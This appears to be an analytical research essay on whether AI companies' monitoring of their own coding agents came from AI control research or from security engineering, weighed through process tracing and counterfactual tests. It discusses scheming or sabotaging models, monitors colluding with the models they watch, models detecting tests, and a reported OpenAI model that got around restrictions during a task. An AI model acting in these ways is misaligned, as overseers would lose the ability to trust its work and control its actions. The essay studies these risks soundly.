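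RAND's plan first addresses insiders at the third of these levels, where it recommends an insider-threat programme, automated anomaly detection, manual monitoring of sensitive activity and attack exercises that include insider threats. The fourth level adds occasional integrity tests for employees and stronger protection for monitoring logs. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger and deserved serious effort. A company that thought to apply these recommendations to AI agents could have built much of today's agent monitoring from them.

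RAND gives company employees as its example of insiders, and none of its 38 routes involves a model trying to steal anything for its own purposes. The nearest case is a model that runs harmful code for an attacker who has fed it a malicious prompt. RAND chose to study only the theft of weights, which explains why it doesn't discuss an agent that spoils research or deletes data, but not why it leaves out a model that copies its own weights out of the company. Paul Christiano, whom RAND thanks for contributing to the report's ideas, was writing about AI control by 2016, so at least one adviser knew of the broader worry.

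Anthropic's security standards kept the same focus for some time. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes a later version of the company's safety policy, which lists the attackers that one security standard must withstand, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees". The company's own models are not on the list. This standard concerned only the theft of model weights, so Anthropic may have dealt with misbehaving models elsewhere in its policies.

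These documents are strong evidence that early security planning for AI companies did not treat the model as a possible insider, but weaker evidence of what security staff would have done once agents arrived. In July 2023 no AI company had agents doing a large share of its engineering, and a security team can reasonably leave out a threat that hardly exists yet. That justifies the omission in Anthropic's short post better than the one in RAND's report. RAND was planning for models well beyond those of its time, and its fifth level included measures that might take years to build, so RAND could also have planned for a model acting on its own.

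### Grading the eight parts

Each of the eight parts of current practice gets one of three ratings against the baseline. "Available" means a competent security organisation could have used its existing methods on AI agents with little change. "Available with adaptation" means the method existed but needed a new target or substantial redesign. "Absent" means security and abuse teams had no established equivalent.

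| Part | Grade in late 2023 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Available | Auditors already recorded the actions of programs as well as people |
| Access limits | Available | Least privilege covered programs from the start, and large technology companies already used two-party control |
| Automated review | Available with adaptation | Existing tools looked for unusual users or abusive customers, and had to be redirected at the model's own work |
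| Human escalation | Available | Security and abuse teams already passed suspicious cases to investigators |
| Threat model that includes the company's own model | Absent | The published plans treated people as insiders and the model as property to protect |
| Performance measures | Available with adaptation | Coverage and response time were familiar, but measuring recall required examples of misaligned behaviour |
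| Adversarial testing | Available with adaptation | Security teams already tested their defences against intruders and human insiders, but not against a misaligned model |
| Published risk reports | Absent | Companies reported on hostile users, but security teams did not usually publish assessments of the danger from their own systems |

Some of the "available" grades are debatable. CSET warns that people cannot keep up with thousands of agents, which is a good reason to automate the early stages of review. But once software has narrowed down the cases, handing one to a person is the same step Anderson described in 1980. Flynn complains that job-based permissions break down for agents, which might also justify grading access limits one step lower. But the underlying rule, that an account should have only the access its current task needs, does not have to change.

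Adversarial testing came close to the top grade. Kelly described airport security officials who try to get prohibited items past their own screeners, and said that American agencies routinely attack their own computer systems to find weaknesses. Companies also send staff fake phishing emails, and he admitted to having fallen for one. A security team could therefore have organised an exercise against its agent monitoring quite easily. The missing step was to have someone play the model, which is hard to imagine before the model appears in the threat model. (Companies can also test a model in ways that would be illegal or impractical with an employee.)

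The threat model is the hardest part to grade and probably the most important. A grade below "available with adaptation" seems better supported. A computer scientist could argue for the higher grade, which would leave control research less to claim, because work on confinement had dealt since the 1970s with programs that had legitimate access to data but could not be trusted with it. But the specialists who wrote about protecting advanced AI models in 2023 and 2024 had this idea available and did not apply it to the models in their published plans.

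An "absent" grade doesn't automatically give control research the credit, as the published risk reports show. Security teams had good reasons to keep their weaknesses private, and RAND accepted that companies cannot responsibly share everything about the threats they face. But by the end of 2023, AI companies had begun to publish policies that matched safeguards to the dangers of their models. RAND cites Anthropic's from September and OpenAI's from December. Anthropic's came out before Redwood's first control paper and OpenAI's in the same month, so the practice of explaining these risks publicly may owe more to the people who wrote those policies than to control researchers or security engineers.

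## Isolating what control research added

Some parts of current practice go beyond what security and abuse teams had by late 2023. They draw on four ideas: treating the model as a possible adversary, assessing its capabilities instead of its goals, distrusting the monitor too, and measuring how well safeguards work by attacking them. All four have precedents in computer security. Earlier AI safety writers had also arrived at some of them, which reduces the credit due to both sides of the dispute.

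### The model as a possible adversary

The closest precursor in security is the confinement problem. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, saw the program's owner as the threat and the program as only a tool the owner might use to collect a customer's data.

Lampson noticed a second danger, that the program might do its job badly. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but thought this danger less troubling because the customer would have the wrong results as evidence. An AI company can't rely on having that evidence. Google DeepMind's list of threats includes an agent sabotaging research and hiding the flaws. This danger becomes one of the hardest to deal with when the program itself might deceive people.

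Others suspected the program itself before control researchers did. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human-level ability across many tasks, without knowing its motives. They imagined an AGI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest score. It exploits bugs in the game, then bugs in the software running the game, and ends up running its own code on a server. Its only goal throughout is a higher score, and nobody intended it to attack anything.

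A year later, the same researchers, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, went further in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They warned that an unsafe AGI would probably try to falsify tests or monitoring, and they included a preliminary threat model with the AI as the attacker. They also cited older work by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The basic suspicion was therefore in print at least six years before Redwood's first paper on control.

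Babcock and colleagues' work on containment is hard to assign to either control research or security engineering. They called containment "a special case of dealing with untrusted code" and started from the principle of least privilege, which supports crediting security engineering. But they also found that no existing security tool met all their requirements, and in 2017 they placed their research at the intersection of cybersecurity, machine learning and AI safety.

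Control research did change the setting. Babcock and colleagues mainly wanted to test an AGI in a laboratory, and regarded containment as a temporary aid until developers could build systems that did not need it. Redwood wanted to get useful work out of models that might be scheming. A laboratory can cut a test system off from almost everything, but a coding agent is useless without access to the company's code. Earlier writers on AI safety deserve the credit for the idea of suspecting the model. Judging by content alone, control research is the most likely source of the threat model in its current form, in which the suspected model does useful work and has the access that work requires.

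### Ability instead of intention

Control researchers ask whether a model could defeat a safeguard, and leave open whether it would try to. Security staff already think about human attackers in much the same way. In its founding essay, Redwood Research describes how a company considers attackers with different resources, including compromised employees, and argues that even each attacker's best strategy would probably fail. Lampson had similarly treated software confinement as a constraint that someone places on a program, so the customer does not need to know whether the program is honest.

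Writers on AI safety had often asked the same question about very powerful systems, and their answers were discouraging. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier judgement that most researchers thought confinement could not be maintained. It also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people.

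The proof uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for all programs, whether a program ever finishes. For any program P, we can build a second program that runs P and does something harmful if P finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether the second program causes harm could also tell whether P finishes, so no procedure can always detect harm.

This result covers all possible programs, but a company has a particular model whose abilities it can test, so it can still collect good evidence that the model fails to get past the company's safeguards. Redwood asked this narrower question about the first AI systems able to transform research, and accepted that its approach would fail for sufficiently powerful ones. That made the problem look like one a company could work on.

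Others had supplied parts of this approach. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues called for upper and lower bounds on an AGI's ability to find security weaknesses at different levels of intelligence. METR had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Redwood describes its evaluations as a generalisation of such tests. Unlike METR's tests, they measure what a model could do against the safeguards a company plans to use.

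When Redwood published the essay, it knew of no research besides its own that explicitly demonstrated evaluations of this kind. A group's claim to have been first deserves some suspicion, but this one is narrow enough that a single earlier example would refute it. Of the four ideas, this seems to be the one that control research has the best claim to have added something to.

The companies have adopted this idea only in part. Google DeepMind follows it closely when it raises its safeguards as models get better at evading detection or doing damage. But Shah and Flynn also write that agents receive permissions according to their "verified behavior", and compare the arrangement to a driving instructor with dual controls. An employee on probation earns trust in a similar way. A scheming agent would behave well on probation too, so good behaviour is weak evidence against scheming, the threat that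 worries control researchers most. Anthropic also still relies on evidence about motives when it argues that its models are unlikely to attempt sabotage.

### Doubting the monitor

Lampson's solution depended on a supervisor, the part of a computer system that manages the other programs. Nobody could confine the supervisor, so the customer had to trust it, and Lampson warned that a trustworthy one was hard to write. Organisations face the same problem with people. They bring in independent auditors, or require two employees to approve a sensitive action, to avoid depending on one person's honesty.

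These arrangements work best when the people are independent. Suppose one employee in a hundred is disloyal. If each employee's loyalty is independent of the others', both members of a randomly chosen pair will be disloyal about once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose a model has a one in a hundred chance of having a hidden harmful aim. A second copy of the model would very probably share the aim, so the chance that both have it stays close to one in a hundred. Adding a second copy as a monitor therefore gives far less protection than adding a second employee.

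Commenting on Google DeepMind's plan, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that the whole system of oversight breaks if a monitor protects the model it is supposed to watch.

Security engineers already had the general rule that someone must check the checker. Containment researchers added that an AI system should not be able to alter its own logs or remove the devices meant to shut it down. That protects a monitor from tampering, but it doesn't prevent a monitor from colluding with the model it watches. By its own account, Redwood was not the first to worry about collusion. Control researchers turned that worry into the practical question of which model a company should trust as a monitor. CSET explains that they tend to trust older, less capable models more, because more advanced ones may be more likely to form unwanted goals and hide them.

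Company practice doesn't clearly show what control research added. Anthropic has at times used older Claude models to monitor newer ones, which fits control researchers' advice, but it may have chosen them because older models can be cheaper and staff usually know them better. OpenAI monitors its coding agents with its most capable models, according to *ControlConf 2026*. This may catch more mistakes, but it gives less protection if the most capable models are the ones to worry about. Google DeepMind's plan is clearer evidence of control research's influence because it specifies "trusted" AI systems as supervisors.

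### Testing by attack

Governments and companies were testing their defences by attacking them long before 2023. In 2025 Shlegeris asked Kelly how far they could test people in the same way. Kelly said that American investigators need grounds for suspicion before they run a sting operation, and that picking an employee at random and trying to tempt them to sell secrets would be highly unusual. Investigators might also entrap someone by inducing a crime the person was not otherwise inclined to commit. Kelly pointed out that an AI model has no constitutional rights.

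The effort required for stings makes the difference larger. A convincing sting takes skill and a long time, partly because insiders who sell secrets try hard to hide their identities. Shlegeris argued that developers can justify much more effort on a model because they get so much work out of it. He compared the model to an employee who lives for a million years, on whom a company could reasonably spend a thousand person-years of stings.

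Kelly's contrast has limits, because phishing tests and airport drills already target staff whom nobody suspects. These mostly detect carelessness, though, and Kelly had never heard of anyone losing a job over a phishing test. A second limit is that a sting tests the employee, whereas control researchers mainly want to test the safeguard. Companies could always test their safeguards by paying someone to play a disloyal employee and seeing how far that person got.

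With a model, however, the company can test its safeguards against the same model it is worried about. Staff can instruct or train a copy to attack, count how often it succeeds, then change the safeguard and try again. No employer could have a real employee attempt hundreds of crimes. The company still can't fully trust the results, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Google DeepMind expects its models to become more aware of oversight.

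The idea of having a person play the AI also came before control research. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues proposed "red-team events", in which a security researcher would take the position of an AGI and see what was possible. METR's researcher did roughly this at Anthropic ten years later.

Control research added a standard for interpreting test results. Redwood wants the attackers in a test to be at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be, so that their failure is evidence that the model would fail too. It also makes these tests central to deciding whether a model is safe to use. But Redwood thought that if the tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real figure would probably be between 5% and 20%, because testers miss attacks and may misjudge the model's abilities.

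Security therefore supplied the testing method, and containment researchers suggested putting the AI in the attacker's role. Control research most likely added the attempt to use such tests to estimate how much sabotage a company's safeguards would stop.

### What security reasoning reached by itself

Security staff could adapt to AI agents without assuming that the agents were hostile. Flynn, for example, argues against job-based permissions, which fail when one agent does several jobs. Some companies and software vendors give an agent the same access as the employee it works for, but Flynn told Kahn that as companies automate more of their work, it may no longer be clear which employee that is. He thinks access should depend on the agent's current task.

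Even an agent with perfectly good aims would be dangerous if it held the permissions of five jobs, because an outside attacker who took it over would get all five. Flynn's remedy also uses familiar tools. It applies least privilege to each task and adds a monitor that checks the agent's behaviour against what is normal for that task. Denning proposed similar monitoring for individual users in 1987. A security leader could therefore reach a conclusion specific to AI from ordinary security reasoning, which is evidence against the assumption that security teams would simply have applied their employee rules to agents.

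Flynn's argument is weaker evidence that the security side would have reached the rest. He was speaking in June 2026 about a plan named after AI control, so nobody can tell how far he would have got without that field. His argument also concerns access and unusual behaviour, which security teams already understood well. It doesn't address an agent that deliberately makes its behaviour look normal, which is the case where the adversarial assumption matters most.

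### The objection from what monitors catch

The benefits of monitoring so far might come from catching ordinary errors rather than the scheming people fear. Most of the behavior Google DeepMind flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, and OpenAI's early results look similar. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reported in March 2026 that no real conversation had reached the top severity level of OpenAI's monitor, which covers serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 had triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

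Ordinary fault detection can look for unexpected deletions, compare the agent's work with the request and alert someone. If the monitors catch little beyond such faults, the companies might have benefited nearly as much without treating their models as adversaries.

This objection is mostly right about the benefit, but it does not settle where the design came from. The American military built GPS for its own forces, though most GPS users today are civilians. Similarly, a company could design a monitor to catch saboteurs and find that it mostly catches clumsy agents.

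The design is better evidence of its builders' intentions. OpenAI reserved its highest severity level for a kind of behaviour that its monitor had not found in real use, which would be odd in a system meant only to catch mistakes. Anthropic's monitoring did not pass on the two mass deletions, which suggests that it too was meant to do more than catch mistakes. Neither case shows that this concern came from control research, since older writing on AI safety could have inspired it.

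An overeager agent can also behave somewhat like an adversary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model got around restrictions while pursuing its task. OpenAI attributes this to the model's persistence and does not suggest that it was scheming. But a safeguard designed only for accidents may not stop an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish. Safeguards designed for an adversary should do better, so assuming an adversary may already be useful even if no current model schemes.

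OpenAI's response to the problem also gives the objection some support. The company paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It then added monitoring of entire tasks and restored limited access. A company could learn from such incidents that it needs stronger safeguards without first accepting a theory about hidden aims.

People who credit control research therefore can't count every mistake a monitor catches as a benefit of that research, only those that ordinary fault detection would have missed. A fair comparison would run both kinds of detector on the same records, but Shah and Flynn report only that their work took the company beyond simple keyword filters. That is a weak comparison, since a good fault detector would also do more than search for keywords.

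Much of the value of the adversarial assumption must then come from protecting against future models. The main speakers at ControlConf largely agreed that most of the risk is still to come. Aryan Bhatt, one of the speakers, also warned that many current techniques could become obsolete or need substantial changes if companies lose the ability to read their models' reasoning. Control research may have shaped the monitoring that companies use now but prevented little harm so far. Some of what it contributed may have to be replaced before companies ever need it against a scheming model.

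## Tracing how the ideas reached the companies

Even if control research had something to add, it deserves no credit for the companies' monitoring unless someone at those companies used it. To find out whether anyone did, we need evidence about particular decisions. Political scientists often study single cases by process tracing. They work out what evidence each rival explanation would have left, then look for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such evidence and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

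### The four tests

A "straw in the wind" is evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. The stable's dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that it knew the visitor, who may have been Straker.

An explanation that fails a "hoop" test is ruled out, but passing the test proves little. For example, Simpson remained a suspect because he owned a possible murder weapon, but many innocent people own one too.

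"Smoking gun" evidence strongly confirms an explanation, though an explanation can be true without it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", for example, someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curry. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for curry to be served, so the plot began there.

A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. One piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, so investigators usually combine several. The curry rules out Simpson because he did not belong to the household, and Straker could not have struck himself so hard. A few weaker clues then point to the correct explanation, that the horse kicked him.

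Probabilities make the tests easier to compare. Let P(E|H) be the chance of finding evidence E if explanation H is true, and P(E|R) the chance if a rival R is true. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of H against R after finding E = odds before × P(E|H) / P(E|R)

In a hoop test, P(E|H) is close to 1, so failing to find E counts heavily against H. With a smoking gun, P(E|R) is close to 0, so finding E raises the odds of H many times over. A doubly decisive test has both properties, and for a straw in the wind the ratio P(E|H)/P(E|R) is close to 1. In a note added in 2019, Collier recommended Bayesian tools because real evidence varies by degree instead of fitting into four categories. For example, the surgical knife Straker was carrying is a smoking gun if a trainer would almost never carry one, but only a straw in the wind if carrying one was merely unusual.

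Control research and security engineering could both have shaped the same monitor, unlike the suspects in Collier's murder case, who are competing explanations. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. Evidence that a company borrowed from security therefore doesn't show that it ignored control research. The rival to influence from control research is the explanation that the company borrowed only the field's label.

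Ideas are also harder to trace than money or orders. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, notes that the easiest evidence to find is what people say about their reasons, which they may distort to look better. He sets two "hoop tests", which a claim of influence must pass but which don't prove it. The idea must have existed in some prominent form before the decision, and the decision-makers must have come across it.

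Jacobs cites Alastair Iain Johnston's study of China's shift towards cooperation on arms control. Many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes, often before the shift, so they could have learned new views there. But China mostly joined agreements that required its military to give up little and avoided those that would seriously constrain it. Johnston concluded that contact with the new ideas could not explain the change.

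### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Redwood's first paper on control came out two and a half years before Google DeepMind's roadmap, early enough to have influenced it. CSET notes that Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presented control as a second "line of defense" for when a model is misaligned. Some of the company's researchers had therefore accepted the idea in print well before the roadmap appeared.

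The evidence of contact is in the acknowledgements, where Shah and Flynn list 17 people, including Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, without giving their employers. Shlegeris led Redwood the whole time it was developing control, and in a February 2025 talk he called Greenblatt a coworker. Stastny had commented on CSET's explainer about control, so he was at least in touch with people in the field. A historian would still need to confirm where all three worked while Google DeepMind was preparing the roadmap.

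Acknowledgments like these show that there was contact, but not how much it mattered. One of the three may have suggested the plan's central assumption, or may have only corrected two sentences the week before publication. Even if the contribution was large, the company might have managed without it. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, explains why this is hard to settle. Traces can show that each step in a story happened, but to know whether one step depended on another, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. For example, one study of the Second Chechen War described how foreign fighters arrived, schools and training camps opened, and radical tactics such as suicide bombing followed. A critic objected that the study offered no evidence of what would have happened without the camps.

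Wang's partial solution is to examine the details of the result, because different causes tend to produce different details. Two students may give the same correct answer independently, but if they also share a strange mistake, one probably copied from the other.

Several details in the roadmap point to security engineering. The clearest is its list of threats, which is divided into tactics and techniques, as in ATT&CK, the security catalogue the list builds on. This is very strong evidence that security engineering contributed to that part of the plan.

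The executive summary of the *GDM AI Control Roadmap* goes further, crediting "inspiration from cybersecurity" for the plan's worst-case approach to threats and describing many of the 15 measures as building on established security practices that may need some adjustment. This is awkward for people who credit control research, because they tend to regard worst-case thinking about the model as the field's main contribution. But control researchers also took that approach from security, so Google DeepMind's staff could have learned it from either group.

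Shah's remark about borrowing from security has the same ambiguity. Kahn reports him saying that security already deals with employees who might be malicious, and that the company can apply those methods to a new setting. He added that "AI is systematically different from humans." Redwood had been comparing models to compromised employees since its founding essay, so someone who had learned about insider threats entirely from Redwood could have said the same thing. The remark is good evidence that security ideas reached the plan, but it doesn't show whether they came from Flynn's department or through control research. Axios also described the company as borrowing from cybersecurity, but that adds little because both outlets were covering the same announcement on the same day.

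Other details point to control research. The *GDM AI Control Roadmap* calls AI control "a nascent field" in its abstract and says the company expects its plan to change as the field does. The company was therefore presenting the plan as part of that field. It could have done so just to use the label, though, so the statement is only weak evidence.

One of the proposed monitors is better evidence that control research influenced the plan. Kahn describes it as a less sophisticated but trusted model that reads an agent's reasoning. Security engineers often call a component "trusted" when the system's safety depends on it, however capable it is. Control researchers use the word for older, weaker models. The company might have chosen a weaker model to save money, but that wouldn't explain why it called the model trusted. This detail is unusual enough that it seems close to conclusive evidence.

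The roadmap also sets the standard that the company should be better at detecting and preventing attacks than its agents are at hiding and carrying them out. This standard compares abilities, not intentions, as Redwood recommends. But a security engineer could easily set the same standard for human intruders, so this is only slight evidence for crediting control research.

Authorship is also weak evidence of who led the work. The technical report has seven research authors, including Shah, while Flynn is named in the acknowledgments. Safety researchers may have led the work with support from the security department, but the author list gives no job titles, and some of the seven may have come from security.

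| Trace | Whose influence it tests | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control papers appeared before the roadmap | Control research | Hoop | Passes |
| Shlegeris and Greenblatt are among those thanked | Control research | Hoop | Passes, but only shows contact |
| The plan's name | Control research | Straw in the wind | Very weak, since a borrowed label would produce it too |
| A weaker model called "trusted" | Control research | Close to a smoking gun | Passes |
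| A security head signed the announcement | Security engineering | Hoop | Passes, but only shows involvement |
| The threat list builds on ATT&CK | Security engineering | Smoking gun | Passes, for the threat list |
| Shah's remark about borrowing | Security engineering | Straw in the wind, or somewhat stronger | Passes, but the route is unclear |

No single trace here settles the question, but together they make it unlikely that Google DeepMind borrowed only the label. Suppose influence from control research and a borrowed label start out equally likely. As an illustration, we might put the chance of seeing the thanks at 0.9 if control research influenced the plan and 0.6 if the company borrowed only the label, and the chance of seeing the "trusted" weaker model at 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The odds would then be 1.5 × 5, or 7.5 to 1, in favour of influence. The real odds should be lower,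 though still in favour of influence, because the calculation treats the two traces as independent, and one author who knew the control literature well could have been responsible for both.

All of this concerns the written plan. The prototype came earlier, and Redwood's staff may have seen a draft of the report only after the prototype was running. There is much less public evidence about why the company built the prototype.

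### The wider record

CSET found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published no papers on control between January 2022 and July 2024, which makes it less likely that their safety researchers had developed the field in parallel. But Redwood didn't name the field until December 2023, after 23 of those 31 months had passed, so someone sorting papers could have missed related work under other names. Security departments also publish few research papers about their internal tools, so the count is almost no evidence of what they were building.

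By 2025, CSET saw signs of interest in control. Anthropic's new Safeguards Research Team was studying it, among other subjects, and researchers at all three companies had published on monitoring models' written reasoning. But control had not made "a significant appearance" in the leading companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which they promise certain safeguards once their models reach certain abilities.

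The frameworks show that companies had made few public promises about monitoring, but they are a poor guide to when it began, because formal policy can lag well behind practice. They are therefore weak evidence that control research had little influence. Anthropic was already using a model to review its internal agents by the middle of that year. Similarly, Kahn reports that when Google DeepMind published its roadmap in June 2026, it still only hoped to add the plan to its safety framework later.

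Conferences gave researchers and company staff a chance to meet. The first ControlConf took place in March 2025. *ControlConf 2026* describes the second, a two-day meeting in April 2026 where 200 researchers, engineers and policy specialists gathered, and representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the control measures they were already using internally. The second meeting can't have caused monitoring that was already running, but it shows that staff at both companies were willing to describe their work as control. The first meeting was early enough to have influenced Anthropic's monitoring, but showing that it did would require at least an attendance list and some sign that an attendee changed the design.

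Control researchers also approached security staff directly. In his talk, Shlegeris said he had looked for useful comparisons in fields such as chemical-plant safety, coast guard patrols and coup prevention. He found computer security, particularly insider threats, by far the most relevant. He also argued that control would "not entirely follow from security" and invited people with insider-threat experience to work on it.

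One audience member pointed out that AI developers already had models check other models' outputs for content moderation, and asked how far those tools would carry over. Another recalled spies who had worked in counterintelligence, where their job was to catch spies. These security specialists clearly understood the problem within minutes and had relevant experience. But they had just heard a talk on AI control, so we can't tell from their questions whether they would have raised the problem unprompted.

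People are often easier to trace than ideas. Jacobs recommends following "carriers", people with well-known views who move into positions of influence. In a study he cites, Margaret Weir traced the spread of Keynesian economics partly this way. Keynesian economists found posts in the American government in the 1930s, but the British Treasury largely kept them out until the Second World War. Britain adopted Keynesian policies later than the United States but kept to them more steadily because its new economists had permanent posts.

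This approach gives stronger evidence about Anthropic than anything public does about Google DeepMind. According to FAR.AI, Anthropic had a dedicated control team by about spring 2025, roughly when it began using a model to review its agents' work. By February 2026, a control researcher was reading the flagged cases. Jacobs warns that leaders may hire people who carry an idea to lend respectability to something the leaders already wanted. But a company that only wanted respectability would have little reason to make those people read transcripts every week. Control researchers therefore very probably shaped Anthropic's monitoring, though we still don't know who first proposed it.

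Anthropic's risk reports are useful here because they describe who does which job. A historian should also count how often the reports cite control papers and security standards, but those counts would be weaker evidence. A report may cite a control paper as background to a system that already exists, or a security standard because customers and regulators expect to see it.

OpenAI is the company most likely to have come to monitoring by a different route. CSET found that by 2025 it had signalled less interest in control than the other two companies, although its researchers were studying how to monitor models' written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reads that reasoning and, against control researchers' usual advice, uses the company's most capable models. OpenAI's monitoring may have grown mainly out of this related research on written reasoning, and its staff may have adopted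 the word "control" later. There is little evidence about Meta beyond FAR.AI's note that the company has included tests for sabotage in a recent system card, the report a company publishes about a new model.

### Why citations mislead

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for an idea becoming so familiar that people stop mentioning where it came from. His own phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" is an example, since most people who use it have never heard of him.

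The same thing could happen to control research. An engineer who joins an AI company in 2026 may find it obvious that an agent could work against the company, and may sincerely say that nobody needed a research paper to think of it. The more widely accepted the idea is within a company, the less reason its staff have to cite anyone, so a lack of citations is only weak evidence that the research had no influence.

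Security engineering has probably lost more credit this way. Its ideas have had decades to become common sense, and few people who limit an agent's permissions cite the 1970s research behind the practice. Control papers are recent and their authors are still active, so a writer is more likely to remember the papers. Counting citations would therefore favour control research.

Labels can mislead in the opposite direction. Once a field becomes fashionable, a team may give its name to a tool built for other reasons, and outsiders may do the same. FAR.AI counts Claude Code's "auto mode" as one sign that control has become a real field. In this mode, a model decides whether to allow each action so that the user doesn't have to approve every command. But a company could have invented auto mode with no thought of misaligned models, just to spare users constant interruptions without giving up all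 checks. Shlegeris told his audience that he had removed the approval step from his own agent because such interruptions made it worthless.

### Evidence that would settle it

The best evidence would be internal records from before the companies first discussed their monitoring publicly. Jacobs suggests finding the point at which a decision became very likely, then looking at who had shaped it by then. He did this for Britain's pension system of 1925. Ministers first proposed building up a fund, but a committee of civil servants rejected the plan because they thought politicians would spend the money. The civil servants didn't face elections, so their objection more likely reflected a real belief about politicians than a wish to please voters. For an AI company, the equivalent moment might be when a manager first assigned engineers to build a monitor.

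These records would help most:

- **The first design document, with its edit history.** A control origin predicts an early discussion of agents that hide what they do. An origin in ordinary security work predicts a focus on stolen accounts, excessive permissions and accidents.
- **The first tickets** (entries in the system a team uses to track its work). They would show who asked for the monitor, on what date, and whether the request followed an accident or a research discussion.
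- **Budget requests.** These would show which reasons managers expected to persuade their superiors, although a manager might use the most persuasive reason instead of the real one.
- **Comments from outside reviewers, including Redwood's staff.** Comparing drafts from before and after would show whether their advice changed the design or only the wording.
- **Staff records and the author lists of early control papers.** Together they would show who had moved into the companies, and whether they arrived before or after the work began.

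Omissions in these records could be as useful as anything people wrote. Jacobs found that the German officials who designed a public pension in the 1880s never discussed whether later governments might misuse its fund. They thought of the scheme as insurance, and the danger seems not to have occurred to them. If a company's early documents discuss accidental deletion at length but never mention an agent that fakes good behaviour, control research probably had little to do with the original design.

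A dated request from a security engineer might settle the question at a company, if the engineer had no known contact with control researchers and proposed a monitor for deliberate sabotage by the model. It would confirm that the idea arose independently there and rule out the claim that the company's first monitor came from control research. If a control researcher made the first request, and the company approved it over the objections of a security team that saw no need for it, that would be nearly as strong evidence that the monitor did come from control research.

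Interviews could fill gaps in the records. The interviewer should talk to safety and security staff separately, and ask what happened before asking why:

- Who first asked for a monitor on the company's own agents, and what prompted the request?
- What did the team call the project before anyone called it AI control?
- When did you first hear of AI control, and from whom?
- Which existing tools did the team start with, and what did it have to build?
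- Which feature was hardest to justify as protection against accidents, and who argued for keeping it?

The last question applies Johnston's approach. A company that pays for safeguards that only make sense against a scheming model has probably taken that threat seriously. If it adopts only the parts that also catch ordinary mistakes, it may have changed little except the terms it uses.

All of these witnesses have something to gain. Control researchers want their work to have mattered, and so do their funders. Security leaders have a stronger claim to the budget and staff if agent monitoring looks like a natural part of their department. A company's safety researchers may want to share credit with outside colleagues, but they also need the security department's cooperation. Companies may prefer whichever story makes them look most responsible. Google DeepMind, for example, calls its roadmap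 "first-of-its-kind" and also stresses its established security foundations.

Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interest, but that can be hard to judge. Shlegeris appeared to give up some credit when he told a security audience that their field was the closest to his own. He was also trying to recruit them, so the compliment may have helped him. Shah gave up some claim to originality when he told a business magazine that his company borrows from security, but the remark also made an unusual plan sound familiar and sensible. A security engineer who credited a control paper with the idea, or a control researcher who said the monitor was running before they arrived, would be a better witness than either.

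Honest witnesses can also be wrong, because, as Jacobs notes, people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. An engineer who built a monitor to stop accidental deletions may, after two years of conferences on scheming, wrongly remember worrying about scheming from the start. The interviewer should ask each witness for messages or notes from the time, and trust those over memory where they conflict.

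## Testing whether it would have been built anyway

The claim that security teams would have built monitoring anyway is almost impossible to refute, because any monitoring at any future date would make it true. To be testable, it must specify what they would have built, by when and why. One testable version is that, even without AI control research, accidents and outside attacks would have prompted at least two leading AI companies to use software to review most of their internal coding agents' work by June 2026, with people checking the suspicious cases. Google DeepMind published its roadmap that month, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already described systems of roughly this kind.

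Someone could accept this version and still doubt that the companies would have tested their reviewers against deliberate sabotage by the model. The date also matters, because a monitor introduced in 2029 would have been no use against the agents of 2026.

### Rules for the counterfactual

Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 without control research, but we can still judge accounts of what would have happened. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for this in a 1996 book on counterfactuals in world politics. A historian should say exactly what changes and what follows, use assumptions that fit together, and alter as few known facts as possible. The reasoning should also agree with well-supported theories and known statistical patterns, and it should have further consequences that someone can check.

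The smallest change is that Redwood's staff choose a different research subject in 2023. Everyone else carries on, including the researchers who had written about containing AI systems since 2016 and the METR staff who tested what models could do by themselves. One of them might well have developed something like control by 2025. The companies would then have got their monitoring without Redwood, but AI safety researchers would still deserve part of the credit.

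Removing all control research from history is a much larger change. A historian who imagines it has to explain why nobody took up an idea that was already in print. The historian's other assumptions also have to still hold without control research, so they can't include a security officer who got the idea from a control paper.

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, which supports the claim that AI companies would have built this monitoring anyway. But organisations often wait for an accident before they spend money on safety, so without AI control research the same monitoring might have come later.

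The claim has three consequences we can check. Organisations with little exposure to control research should have reached similar ideas at about the same time. Companies should have started monitoring after accidents, attacks or new laws gave them a reason to. And their security staff should already have been planning for agents that behave like hostile insiders.

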